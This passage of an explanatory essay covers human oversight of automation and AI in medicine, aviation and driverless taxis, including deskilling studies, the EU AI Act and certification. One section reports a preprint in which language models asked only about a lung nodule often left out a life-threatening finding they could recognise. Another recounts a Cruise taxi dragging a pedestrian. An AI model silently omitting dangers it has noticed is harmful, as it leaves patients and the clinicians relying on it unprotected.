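The 0.25 is what people without special training can contribute, *K* is the extra capability that comes from practice and training, and *G* is the checker's contribution, which falls to zero when it fails. The chance of detecting an error is

Φ(√*E* − 1.645)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The number 1.645 is the threshold that limits false alarms to 5 per cent.

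Each period, people lose 15 per cent of *K* unless the organisation replaces it. The organisation can keep some routine work for people to practise on or train them separately, and both cost money. It chooses how much of each to provide so as to minimise its total costs, including the expected harm from missed errors.

Training improves detection less when the checker is stronger. If training raises *K* from 1 to 2, detection improves by about 9 percentage points with a weak checker (*G* = 2.25). With a strong one (*G* = 16), detection is already above 99 per cent and improves by only 0.2 points. If the checker has failed, the same training improves detection by about 14 points. But a working checker has only a 3 per cent chance of failing in the next period, so the organisation gives that benefit little weight when it decides how much to spend.

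After a long spell without a failure, the model produces these results:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | *K* | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

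These figures are illustrative because Gan and Gan chose the costs, failure rates and rate of skill loss to show how the mechanism works, rather than estimating them from a real organisation. With the strong checker, *E* is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73. When the checker fails, *E* falls to 0.73, and people detect barely a fifth of the errors. They recover most of the difference within ten periods because the organisation starts rebuilding their skills immediately.

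The organisation in this model foresees the loss of skill and bears the full consequences of every missed error. The strong checker is still the better choice on average. Over a long period that includes failures, the organisation misses 8.8 per cent of errors with the strong checker and 15.0 per cent with the weak one. While the checker is down, however, it misses 41.3 per cent if it has been relying on the strong checker, compared with 23.0 per cent if it has been relying on the weak one. The long-run averages assume that errors are equally common at all times. If a faulty software update disabled the checker and also introduced new errors, the loss of skill would be much more harmful.

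A regulator could set a minimum detection rate during a failure. In the illustration, a 50 per cent minimum adds nothing to the costs of organisations with the weak or medium checker, and about 15 per cent to the costs of the one with the strong checker. Promising to retrain people after the failure would not meet this requirement, because training takes time to work. If people lose 10 per cent of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, a team that needs a capability of at least 1 throughout must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37.

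An organisation has other ways to get through a checker's failure. Reviewers using the strong checker could detect 50.6 per cent of errors when it first fails, instead of 21.5 per cent, if the organisation let them wrongly flag 20 per cent of sound items. The organisation could also keep a second checker or suspend the work until the first one is running again. A pause is practical for a software company that can delay an update, but not for an aircraft in flight.

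The result depends on people and the checker supplying separate evidence that adds up. If the checker instead makes expertise more useful, for example by directing a specialist to a suspicious area that a beginner could not interpret, a better checker may make training more valuable. The model also leaves out automation bias, because it assumes that people use a working checker's evidence properly. Its central claim is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that organisations respond to better checkers in this way. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checker to teams in random order and then testing people without it.

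For such tests, organisers could plant errors in otherwise sound work, but they would need many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the results would be too uncertain to show the loss of skill that the medium-checker organisation's reviewers could suffer in a single period without practice. For routine use, Gan and Gan adapt the reactor rules to require a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests without the checker, and supervised work for reviewers who fall below the minimum.

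### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some of these conditions legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and the design must help them remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

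These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and the safe running of power supplies, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Neither article applies directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own EU safety laws.

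The two articles explicitly cover information, competence and authority. They cover time and motive only by implication, for instance if "support" includes enough staff. The requirement on automation bias may also achieve little by itself, since neither training nor instructions prevented the bias in the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed.

Gan and Gan also point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how an organisation should verify their competence to work when an automated component is unavailable. It has no equivalent of the rule that pilots must make three landings in 90 days. A law that covers both hiring and power supplies could hardly set one figure for every organisation, but it could have required each to set and test its own.

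Baum and Laux still think that Article 14 can protect people better than Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU rule that restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Having a person approve every decision without thinking might seem enough to avoid that restriction. Data protection authorities advised in 2018 that a token human gesture doesn't count, so the difference is smaller in practice, but Article 14 deals more directly with whether the person can oversee the system effectively.

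### Who takes the blame

Naming an overseer also gives people someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares operators of automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the nearest human takes the blame for a failure, even one they had little power to prevent, and that this protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

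Three Mile Island fits her argument well because an indicator light misled the operators. Air France 447 fits less well because the pilot at the controls could have lowered the nose, although his airline had not trained him for the situation. In both accidents the operators had some control, so the dispute is over how much blame they deserved.

Liu and Xu argue that identifiable people must remain responsible for an AI system, because if people give up control of it entirely, nobody can establish who should answer for what it does. A clear duty can also protect overseers, who can show that they took reasonable care at the critical point. The hiring example in Gaube and colleagues shows the danger of vague roles, since each of the two official overseers could assume that the other would act.

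These positions are compatible if responsibility depends on control. Liu and Xu draw on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they control the process that leads to it. By that standard, the doctor who saw the bleed but couldn't change the patient's priority is responsible for reporting it promptly, and the managers are responsible for leaving nobody on duty with the authority to act.

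In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the Überlingen collision killed the Zurich controller who had been working alone that night. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic control company of negligent homicide over the collision.

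## What AI adds in hospitals, aircraft and cars

People who oversee a device need to know when it is likely to be wrong. A pilot can look up an altimeter's errors in a table, but a learned system's errors are harder to predict because they depend on how closely each new case resembles its training data.

### An altimeter and a polyp detector

An altimeter measures air pressure and converts it into a height, assuming a standard air temperature. In colder air, pressure falls faster with height, so the altimeter reads too high, by about 4 per cent for every 10 degrees Celsius below the standard. When it is −10°C at a sea-level airport, 25 degrees below the standard, an aircraft whose altimeter shows 3,000 feet is only about 2,700 feet up. Pilots find the correction in a table and add it to the minimum heights on their charts. The same table works at every airport because the physics is the same.

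In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any polyps (growths on the bowel wall) that could turn into cancer. A polyp detector analyses the video, scores each part of the picture and draws a box around any part that scores above a threshold. Designers train the detector on video in which experts have marked the polyps.

Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of raised polyps but only 60 per cent of flat ones. If one polyp in ten is flat, it finds

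0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

In a clinic where four in ten polyps are flat, the same detector finds 81 per cent of polyps. The clinic could allow for this if it knew its own mix of polyps and the detection rate for each kind. But nobody has a detection rate for a kind of polyp that was missing from both the training and the test data.

This problem occurs in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals were already using the program when outside researchers tested it on other patients. It scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

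A software update can also change the errors a program makes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a program on the same kind of breast X-rays. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older one. For cancers found between screenings, the two versions' results were almost identical, at 44.5 and 45.0 per cent. A hospital that has measured one version's errors therefore has to measure the next version's too.

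Sánchez distinguishes instruments, which supply data for a doctor to interpret, from AI systems, which supply the interpretation. The boundary isn't sharp, though. A pulse oximeter converts light absorption into an oxygen level using a curve that its makers fitted to measurements on volunteers. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues studied American patients whose oximeters showed oxygen levels of 92 to 96 per cent. Blood tests showed a level below 88 per cent in about 12 per cent of the Black patients and 4 per cent of the white patients. Gaps in the data used to develop an instrument can evidently make it less accurate for some patients. An AI polyp detector is harder to check for such errors, because it can have millions of adjustable values instead of a single curve.

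### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that a learned system can help doctors perceive more comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In the AI group, a program scored the X-rays from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

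*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening.

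| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

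Screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, by more than 20 per cent. It narrowly succeeded, with a plausible range from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise.

The interval-cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that the next screening round would have caught in time, and a few might never have harmed anyone. All of them count as successes in the rise from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is when treatment works best. But as Sánchez points out, the trial did not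 measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

Most of the reduction in readings came from dropping the second radiologist. Each woman's X-rays were read 1.15 times on average in the AI group, instead of 2.07. The remaining radiologist also saw the program's marks, so their opinion was not independent of the program's. MASAI shows that this arrangement worked better overall than two radiologists, but not how well the radiologist performs when the program misses a cancer. In smaller experiments that Sánchez reviews, readers' accuracy fell sharply in such cases.

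The benefit may also be limited to tasks like this one, in which the program looks for one kind of thing in an image. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written cases and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92, but access to it barely helped the doctors. Written cases are, however, very different from consultations with patients.

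### Colonoscopy when the AI is off

A polyp detector improves perception while it is running, and Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when it is switched off in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The four Polish clinics they studied had introduced a detector in late 2021 as part of a trial. The detector was turned on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

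The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before the clinics introduced the detector with those from three months after. They left out the first 100 at each clinic after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the detector. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a polyp that can become cancerous) or cancer in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

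The study had no comparison clinics without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall in the detection rate. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The rate still fell after adjusting for age and sex, but the clinics had no recorded reason for the examination in more than a third of cases. The clinics also seem to have become busier, and hurried doctors may search less thoroughly. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from the earlier period and 1,382 from the later one, counting those done with and without AI.

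The colonoscopies with AI are another reason for caution, because doctors found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of them, less than they had found without AI a few months earlier. Randomised trials suggest that such detectors raise the rate by about 8 percentage points, so it should have been around 36 per cent if nothing else had changed. The rates with and without AI would both be low if doctors had stopped searching carefully, but also if the patients had fewer adenomas.

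The researchers told The Hospitalist that the decline was larger in clinics with higher starting rates. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. The pattern could also be regression to the mean, since a clinic's rate will tend to fall back towards its average after an unusually good autumn.

A Norwegian trial has since looked for the same effect and not found it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) They counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

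| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The detector helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss in either group. But the experienced doctors' result doesn't rule out a fall from 28 per cent to about 23. The detector hadn't helped them, so they had little reason to become dependent on it. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which a less attentive doctor might miss first. Three of the less experienced doctors did no more than 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

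Together, the studies suggest that a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely to be universal, but a smaller one is still possible. Both measured verification capacity directly by testing doctors without the AI, which few hospitals that use such systems do. A randomised study would have to assign some doctors to work without AI for months, then compare how all the doctors perform without it.

### Hazards outside the assigned task

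A polyp detector flags only polyps, and doctors know that. A general-purpose model can read an entire medical report, so a doctor might assume that anything it doesn't mention is normal. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether that assumption would be safe.

Shin wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans. Each contained a nodule, a small spot on the lung, as well as an unrelated danger such as a collapsed lung that was pressing on the heart. Four models received each description with different instructions. When the instruction was to report every important finding, the models mentioned the danger almost every time. When it was to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, they did so much less often:

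| Model | Mentioned the danger when asked about the nodule |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

The models could therefore recognise the danger but left it out. All four also omitted it every time they were told to report only the nodule, which is less surprising because they were following an explicit order. In a smaller test of more powerful models, GPT-5 never mentioned the danger when asked about the nodule and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever did, while Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in most cases, even when told not to. More capable models were not reliably safer, and the developer seemed to matter more than model size.

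People make similar mistakes. In an experiment that Shin cites, 83 per cent of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted. The models' omissions were easier to repair. When a second model reread each case and looked for anything missing, it found the danger in all 24 cases tested, but it also raised false alerts on 3 of 24 cases with no hidden danger.

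These results come from a single-author preprint. The models read short written descriptions instead of real scans, and other language models judged their answers. The usable GPT-5 results for the nodule question came from only nine cases. The results are enough to show that a high score on the assigned task is a poor guide to what a model will leave out, but the percentages could be quite different in a hospital.

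### Why aviation's software rules don't fit

Aviation authorities approve conventional software largely by tracing its code to written requirements. Engineers write down what the system must do, break this into detailed requirements, and record which requirement each part of the code serves. They test every requirement and check that the tests have exercised all the code. They must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement. In a heading-hold autopilot, for example, an inspector can follow the limit on bank angle from a sentence in a document to a line of code and then to a test.

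A learned system that finds runways in camera images would pass this inspection, but the result would reveal little about how the system behaves. Its code is a fairly short routine that multiplies and adds numbers, and a single test image runs nearly all of it. The system's behaviour comes from the millions of values it multiplies by, and no individual value can be traced to a requirement.

It might seem that enough testing could make up for this. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about

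3/*n*

The usual target for a failure that would destroy an airliner is no more than one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. This is also true for conventional software, which is why regulators came to depend on tracing.

For learned systems, EASA proposes *learning assurance*, which extends the tracing to the data. Developers first define the operating envelope, such as the kinds of runway, weather and light in which the system must work. They then show that the training data cover it, that the training went as planned, and that the model performs well on data it has not seen. They repeat the checks after converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can alter its behaviour. Tan (2026) reports in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that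 ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard for this process, is still a draft.

Some uncertainty will remain about cases that the data do not cover. One remedy, which Tan attributes to the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is to check the learned part with a simpler, well-understood system. A rule-based monitor could compare the runway's position in the camera image with a stored map and the aircraft's satellite position, and reject the image if they do not match. A second AI model would be a weaker check because both models could give the same wrong answer, as the Royal Majesty's autopilot and satellite receiver did. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models whose errors overlapped substantially, with high overlap among the most accurate models.

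Engineers can check some AI output without having to trust the model. In a demonstration by Tan, who invented the method, a model wrote a program that generates the shape of part of a wing. The program passed all 23 fixed checks required before anyone could use it. Some of the stress calculations that followed gave favourable results, but there wasn't enough evidence that they were accurate, so an engineer had to judge them. The demonstration covered only one part, but it shows how AI could help design an aircraft without being on board.

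### What the regulators have proposed

EASA bases its requirements for AI on what the AI does. At Level 1, the AI assists a person, for example by suggesting diversion airports. At Level 2, the person and the AI work as a team. EASA's 2024 guidance divides this teamwork into cooperation, in which the AI carries out tasks the person sets, and collaboration, in which they work on a problem together and may propose different solutions. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, which covers Levels 1 and 2 but not the largely independent systems at Level 3.

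The FAA's roadmap is less detailed. It recommends starting with uses where an error would do little harm and applying the experience to more critical ones. It also tells engineers to treat AI as a tool and avoid describing it as if it were a person, since that can make it unclear who is responsible for a design. EASA's language of teams and collaboration fits poorly with this advice. The difference is partly in wording, but a crew that thinks of a program as a colleague may expect it to notice things it was never designed to detect.

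Pilots' organisations want a stricter limit. *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (De Vos, 2026) summarises a joint position of the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations. The two organisations accept AI as a support tool, for example in maintenance and in busy phases of flight. But they say it should offer pilots options rather than directives, that pilots must always be able to override it, and that systems whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct should not be used for safety-critical decisions.

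The associations' demand for options is hard to reconcile with collision avoidance. ACAS X issues instructions to climb or descend, and since the Überlingen collision crews have had to obey such instructions even when a controller contradicts them. Offering a choice of manoeuvres would bring back the danger of two crews choosing the same one. Options make more sense for decisions such as whether to divert, when the crew has several minutes to think.

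### One pilot in the cruise

Manufacturers and airlines have been interested in flying with fewer pilots. Under a plan called extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would handle takeoff and landing, but one would fly the cruise alone while the other rested. According to Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?*, supporters hoped this would eventually lead to airliners with a single pilot and an automated copilot.

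In June 2025 EASA concluded that nobody could yet show that flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. The missing evidence mostly concerned that pilot's condition. Current cockpits can't reliably detect that a pilot is ill or exhausted, or compensate for one who is still groggy after waking. EASA said that new cockpit technology would be needed before any further study of single-pilot flight.

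The machine's ability to fly the aircraft is therefore not the main obstacle. A second pilot also checks the first by questioning a strange noise or a misheard instruction and noticing when a colleague has frozen in shock. Talking keeps both pilots alert during hours of monitoring. James Blundell, a researcher at Cranfield University, and his colleagues are studying whether sensors could detect shock from a pilot's face temperature, gaze and speech. The work is at an early stage, according to Communications of the ACM.

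Opponents of single-pilot airliners often cite a Qantas Airbus A380 whose engine exploded near Singapore in 2010. Debris cut hundreds of cables, and the computers produced many messages, including advice to move fuel into damaged tanks. The crew ignored this dangerous advice and landed safely with 469 people on board. The incident shows how badly automation can perform when its sensors are wrecked. It is weaker evidence that airliners need two pilots rather than one, because five pilots were in the cockpit.

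Airlines would save money and pilots would lose jobs, so both have an interest in the answer. The European Cockpit Association welcomed EASA's decision but expects the commercial pressure to continue.

### Driverless taxis

The debate about airliners is over removing one of two pilots, but companies such as Waymo have already removed the only driver from taxis in several American cities. The cars combine cameras, radar and laser sensors. Their software, which is partly based on machine learning, identifies objects around the car, predicts how they will move and chooses a path.

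Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The paper covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver, up to January 2025. The Waymo crash data came from reports the company must file with the US road safety regulator. The human crash rates came from police and mileage records for similar vehicles on the same kinds of road in the same areas.

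Waymo's cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. That figure is based on very few crashes, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Injury crashes with another vehicle at an intersection fell by 96 per cent, with a confidence interval from 87 to 99 per cent. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common. Waymo has since extended the comparison on its website to more than 100 million miles and found similar reductions.

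The researchers work for Waymo, which supplied the mileage. The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so the researchers had to estimate how many there were. These problems could change the size of the reduction, but they would have to be very large to reverse it. Insurance claims, which reflect who was liable, also show a reduction. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found two injury claims in 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would be expected to have about 26.

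The study provides little evidence about deaths so far. The United States has roughly 1.25 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so by the 3/*n* rule a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it was safer. The results apply only to Waymo's cars in the cities and conditions where they drove.

When a Waymo car meets something confusing, such as a blocked road, it can send images and a question to remote staff. They answer or suggest a path but don't drive the car remotely, and the car's software determines how to use the advice. Early in 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 of these assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. That is enough to answer occasional questions but not to watch every journey. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars requested help at dark traffic lights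 at once. The requests piled up, and cars stood still in the road.

Remote staff cannot help in an emergency that lasts a few seconds. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet. The nearest person who could have overruled the software was in an office. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, but a driver in the taxi would very probably have realised that someone was under it.

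### Where people still check the result

| Use | What improves | Who can correct a single result |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Perception | One radiologist for most women, instead of two |
| Polyp detection | Perception, while the detector is on | The doctor doing the colonoscopy |
| Aviation AI at Levels 1 and 2 | Perception and choice of action, if the systems work as planned | The crew or controller using it |
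| Automated eye screening | Access to an expert-level reading | No specialist at the time of the test |
| Driverless taxis | Perception and action | Nobody in time to prevent most crashes |

AI's gains in medicine are almost all in perception. For self-driving taxis, crash figures can't show whether the gains come from perception or action. A car that avoids a collision at an intersection may have seen the other vehicle sooner than a person would, or it may have been driving more slowly.

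Automated eye screening can remove a human check even though the machine takes no physical action. Sánchez describes a trial in which a system trained to look for retinal disease screened 900 people with diabetes. The system gives a result in the clinic without a specialist reviewing the images. It detected 87.2 per cent of the patients with retinal disease, missing about 13 in every 100, and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it. Such screening may still be worthwhile for patients who would otherwise have no examination, and since the damage usually develops slowly, a later screening may catch what an earlier one missed.

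A later check comes too late to correct a driverless taxi's mistake, so people have to find patterns in the mistakes and prevent new ones. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that cameras on its buses had recorded Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses at least 19 times. Waymo changed its software, but the district recorded further violations, and in December the company issued a recall covering more than 3,000 cars.

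## The argument that AI is the next stage

William Ocker, a pilot, and Isaac Jones, a flight surgeon, had studied why people lose their bearings in cloud. In 1935 they predicted in a medical journal, in a passage quoted by Dalitsch, "Today we fly by instruments of precision. Tomorrow by Robot." They expected flying to become safer every year as a result. Airliners had already begun to use autopilots.

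Flying did become much safer, and machines now do most of the steering, though airliners still carry two pilots. But the forecast would have suited the flight computers of the 1980s as well as it suits AI. Anyone who thinks that AI in particular continues this history has to explain what it does for operators, how it affects them and how to deal with its faults. The argument has three premises:

1. AI widens what people can sense and do, as earlier aids did.
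2. Its effects on the people who use it are the ones researchers already know from automation.
3. Engineers, employers and regulators can adapt the remedies that made earlier automation safer.

If all three premises are true, AI is the next stage in a practical sense, because a hospital or an airline can prepare for it using what people learned from autopilots and alarms. Each premise could also fail separately. A program might help doctors find more cancers but cause problems pilots never had, or it might cause familiar problems that hospitals cannot fix.

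### Wider perception and action

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor state the premise about perception and action in its most general form. They point out that people today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but have far more power over their surroundings because they have better knowledge and tools. In their view, AI adds to that power as earlier tools did.

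David Mindell, the historian of the Apollo computer, worked with Jason, a cabled vehicle that explored the seabed and extended the perception of its operators, who sat in a control room on a ship. In *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (2015), an excerpt from his book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, he compares Jason to a telescope, because when it worked well the operators forgot about the vehicle and saw only the seabed. If someone bumped into an operator's chair, the operator could briefly believe that Jason had hit a rock. But Jason had hardly any autonomy. Even when it held a constant depth, the feedback loop ran through a computer on the ship.

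The best evidence for AI itself is the Swedish breast-screening trial, in which radiologists with AI support found more cancer with fewer readings. The trial also illustrates the main objection, that AI may extend perception without extending what any one person perceives. Binoculars let a ship's officer see more, but in the trial one radiologist instead of two read most women's scans, and a driverless taxi has no operator whose senses it could extend.

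A supporter can reply that earlier automation also replaced people. Airliner crews shrank from five people to two while the aircraft became better at navigating. The claim that AI extends perception and action is therefore easier to defend for a hospital or an airline as a whole than for individual operators. Even then, the evidence is strong for breast screening but weak for open-ended diagnosis, where access to GPT-4 barely helped doctors.

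### Familiar effects on the people who use it

*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problems people have when using generative AI are old ones. It reviews studies of people using generative AI, identifies four reasons why the technology sometimes made them less productive, and matches these with decades of research on automation and human performance.

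| Reason for lost productivity | Earlier research | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People check work instead of producing it | Pilots spent time trying to understand the automation instead of flying | Programmers spend long periods reviewing code they didn't write |
| The tool disrupts the way people work | In control rooms, paper-mill operators lost the smells and sounds that told them how the plant was running | Designers have to specify a whole design in advance instead of working step by step |
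| The tool interrupts people | Long, complex interruptions make it harder to resume a task | Long code suggestions break programmers' concentration |
| Easy tasks get easier and hard ones harder | Autopilots save work in straight flight and add to it before landing | AI writes routine code well but puts subtle errors into longer code |

In one experiment, Vaithilingam and colleagues compared programmers using Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, with programmers using ordinary autocomplete. The Copilot users more often failed to finish their tasks, and those who finished were no faster. Copilot users had trouble finding errors because they had no intuition about where a bug might be in code they hadn't written. This fits Wickens and Kessel's finding that people notice failures better in a system they run by hand.

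The parallel between generative AI and earlier automation is closer for some effects than for others. The earlier evidence on interruptions comes mostly from general research on the subject, not from studies of automation. Generative AI can also give different answers to the same prompt, which an autopilot in heading mode doesn't do. Simkute and colleagues treat this as a form of unreliability and cite air traffic controllers who detected conflicts better on their own than with an unreliable aid. That comparison covers how often a tool is wrong, but it doesn't help a user predict when the tool will be wrong.

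A bigger weakness is that most of the evidence comes from early studies of programmers, whose mistakes usually cause delays. A review that sets out to match new problems with old ones is also more likely to find similarities than differences. The medical evidence is mixed so far, since the Polish colonoscopy study found that doctors lost skill after using AI and the Norwegian trial didn't.

The tools have also changed. In a May 2026 post in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they and three colleagues accept that AI agents can now work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. A programmer who leaves an agent to work alone doesn't get a stream of suggestions, so interruptions should matter less. But the programmer has much more unfamiliar code to check at the end, so the problems of checking should get worse. Researchers could test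 both predictions, and confirming them would support the premise better than another list of resemblances.

### Remedies from the flight deck

In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz propose treating AI as a co-pilot that can converse, take over tasks and help monitor the situation, while the person makes the critical decisions and keeps final responsibility. Both work for Microsoft, which sells AI assistants under the name Copilot, so the company has an interest in the comparison.

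They take four problems from aviation: poor vigilance, difficulty taking back control, loss of skill and automation bias. One remedy they suggest considering is to have the machine monitor the person, as a spelling checker does, instead of having the person monitor the machine. The writer stays in practice, and the machine does the monitoring, which people do badly. A terrain warning system similarly monitors the flight while the pilot flies.

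Other remedies concern trust. Sellen and Horvitz want AI systems to give well-calibrated confidence levels, so that answers marked 80 per cent certain are right about 80 per cent of the time. They would show new users examples of wrong output. They also want more research on whether people should see the AI's advice before or after forming their own view, since the order can affect their judgement.

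The co-pilot metaphor is limited, because a human co-pilot holds a licence and can land the aircraft if the captain collapses, whereas a program that checks scans for bleeding can't run the ward. The FAA's advice to avoid describing AI as a person applies here too. Sellen and Horvitz also mention the 1977 Tenerife disaster, the deadliest accident in aviation, in which junior crew members were reluctant to challenge their captain. Airlines learned from it that a good co-pilot must sometimes contradict the captain. An AI co-pilot that does this will be useful only if people can tell when it is right.

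Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, make more specific proposals for medicine. Most of them are eye doctors, and three work in Lufthansa's flight safety department. They recommend that:

- Clinicians handle a minimum number of cases without AI, just as airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when the workload is low or the weather is good.
- Hospitals measure how well clinicians perform without AI. Many people test algorithms, but few test doctors once they have qualified.
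- Clinicians train in simulations in which the AI fails, and sometimes lose access to it without warning. The European Union requires pilots to do 48 hours of simulator training every three years.
- Trainees learn to reason for themselves before they use AI.

They also borrow a rule from pilots, who must reduce automation step by step whenever they no longer understand what it is doing.

Measuring clinicians is harder than it sounds. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a doctor's unaided detection rate has fallen from *p*₁ to *p*₂. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall with the usual 5 per cent significance test, it needs about

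*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases before and the same number after. For a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, as in the Polish study, *n* is about 820. The 19 Polish doctors together did fewer unaided colonoscopies than that in each period. Ong and colleagues' example of good practice is Britain's diabetic eye screening programme, which regularly tests the people who grade its images. Image reading is easier to test because everyone can grade the same set of images with known answers, and the examiners can include as many diseased eyes as they like.

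Ong and colleagues explain where the comparison with aviation fails. Aircraft of one type are nearly identical, but patients vary and make their own decisions. Aviation has well-funded central bodies to enforce safety rules, while responsibility in healthcare is often divided. Generative AI also lacks certified limits like those of an automatic landing system, and nobody yet knows whether engineers can give it limits that clear.

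The missing limits are the most serious problem for the premise about remedies, because instructors can only rehearse failures they can describe. They know how an airspeed probe fails and can reproduce the failure in a simulator. To rehearse a language model's failures, they would have to collect its past mistakes, and the next version might make different ones.

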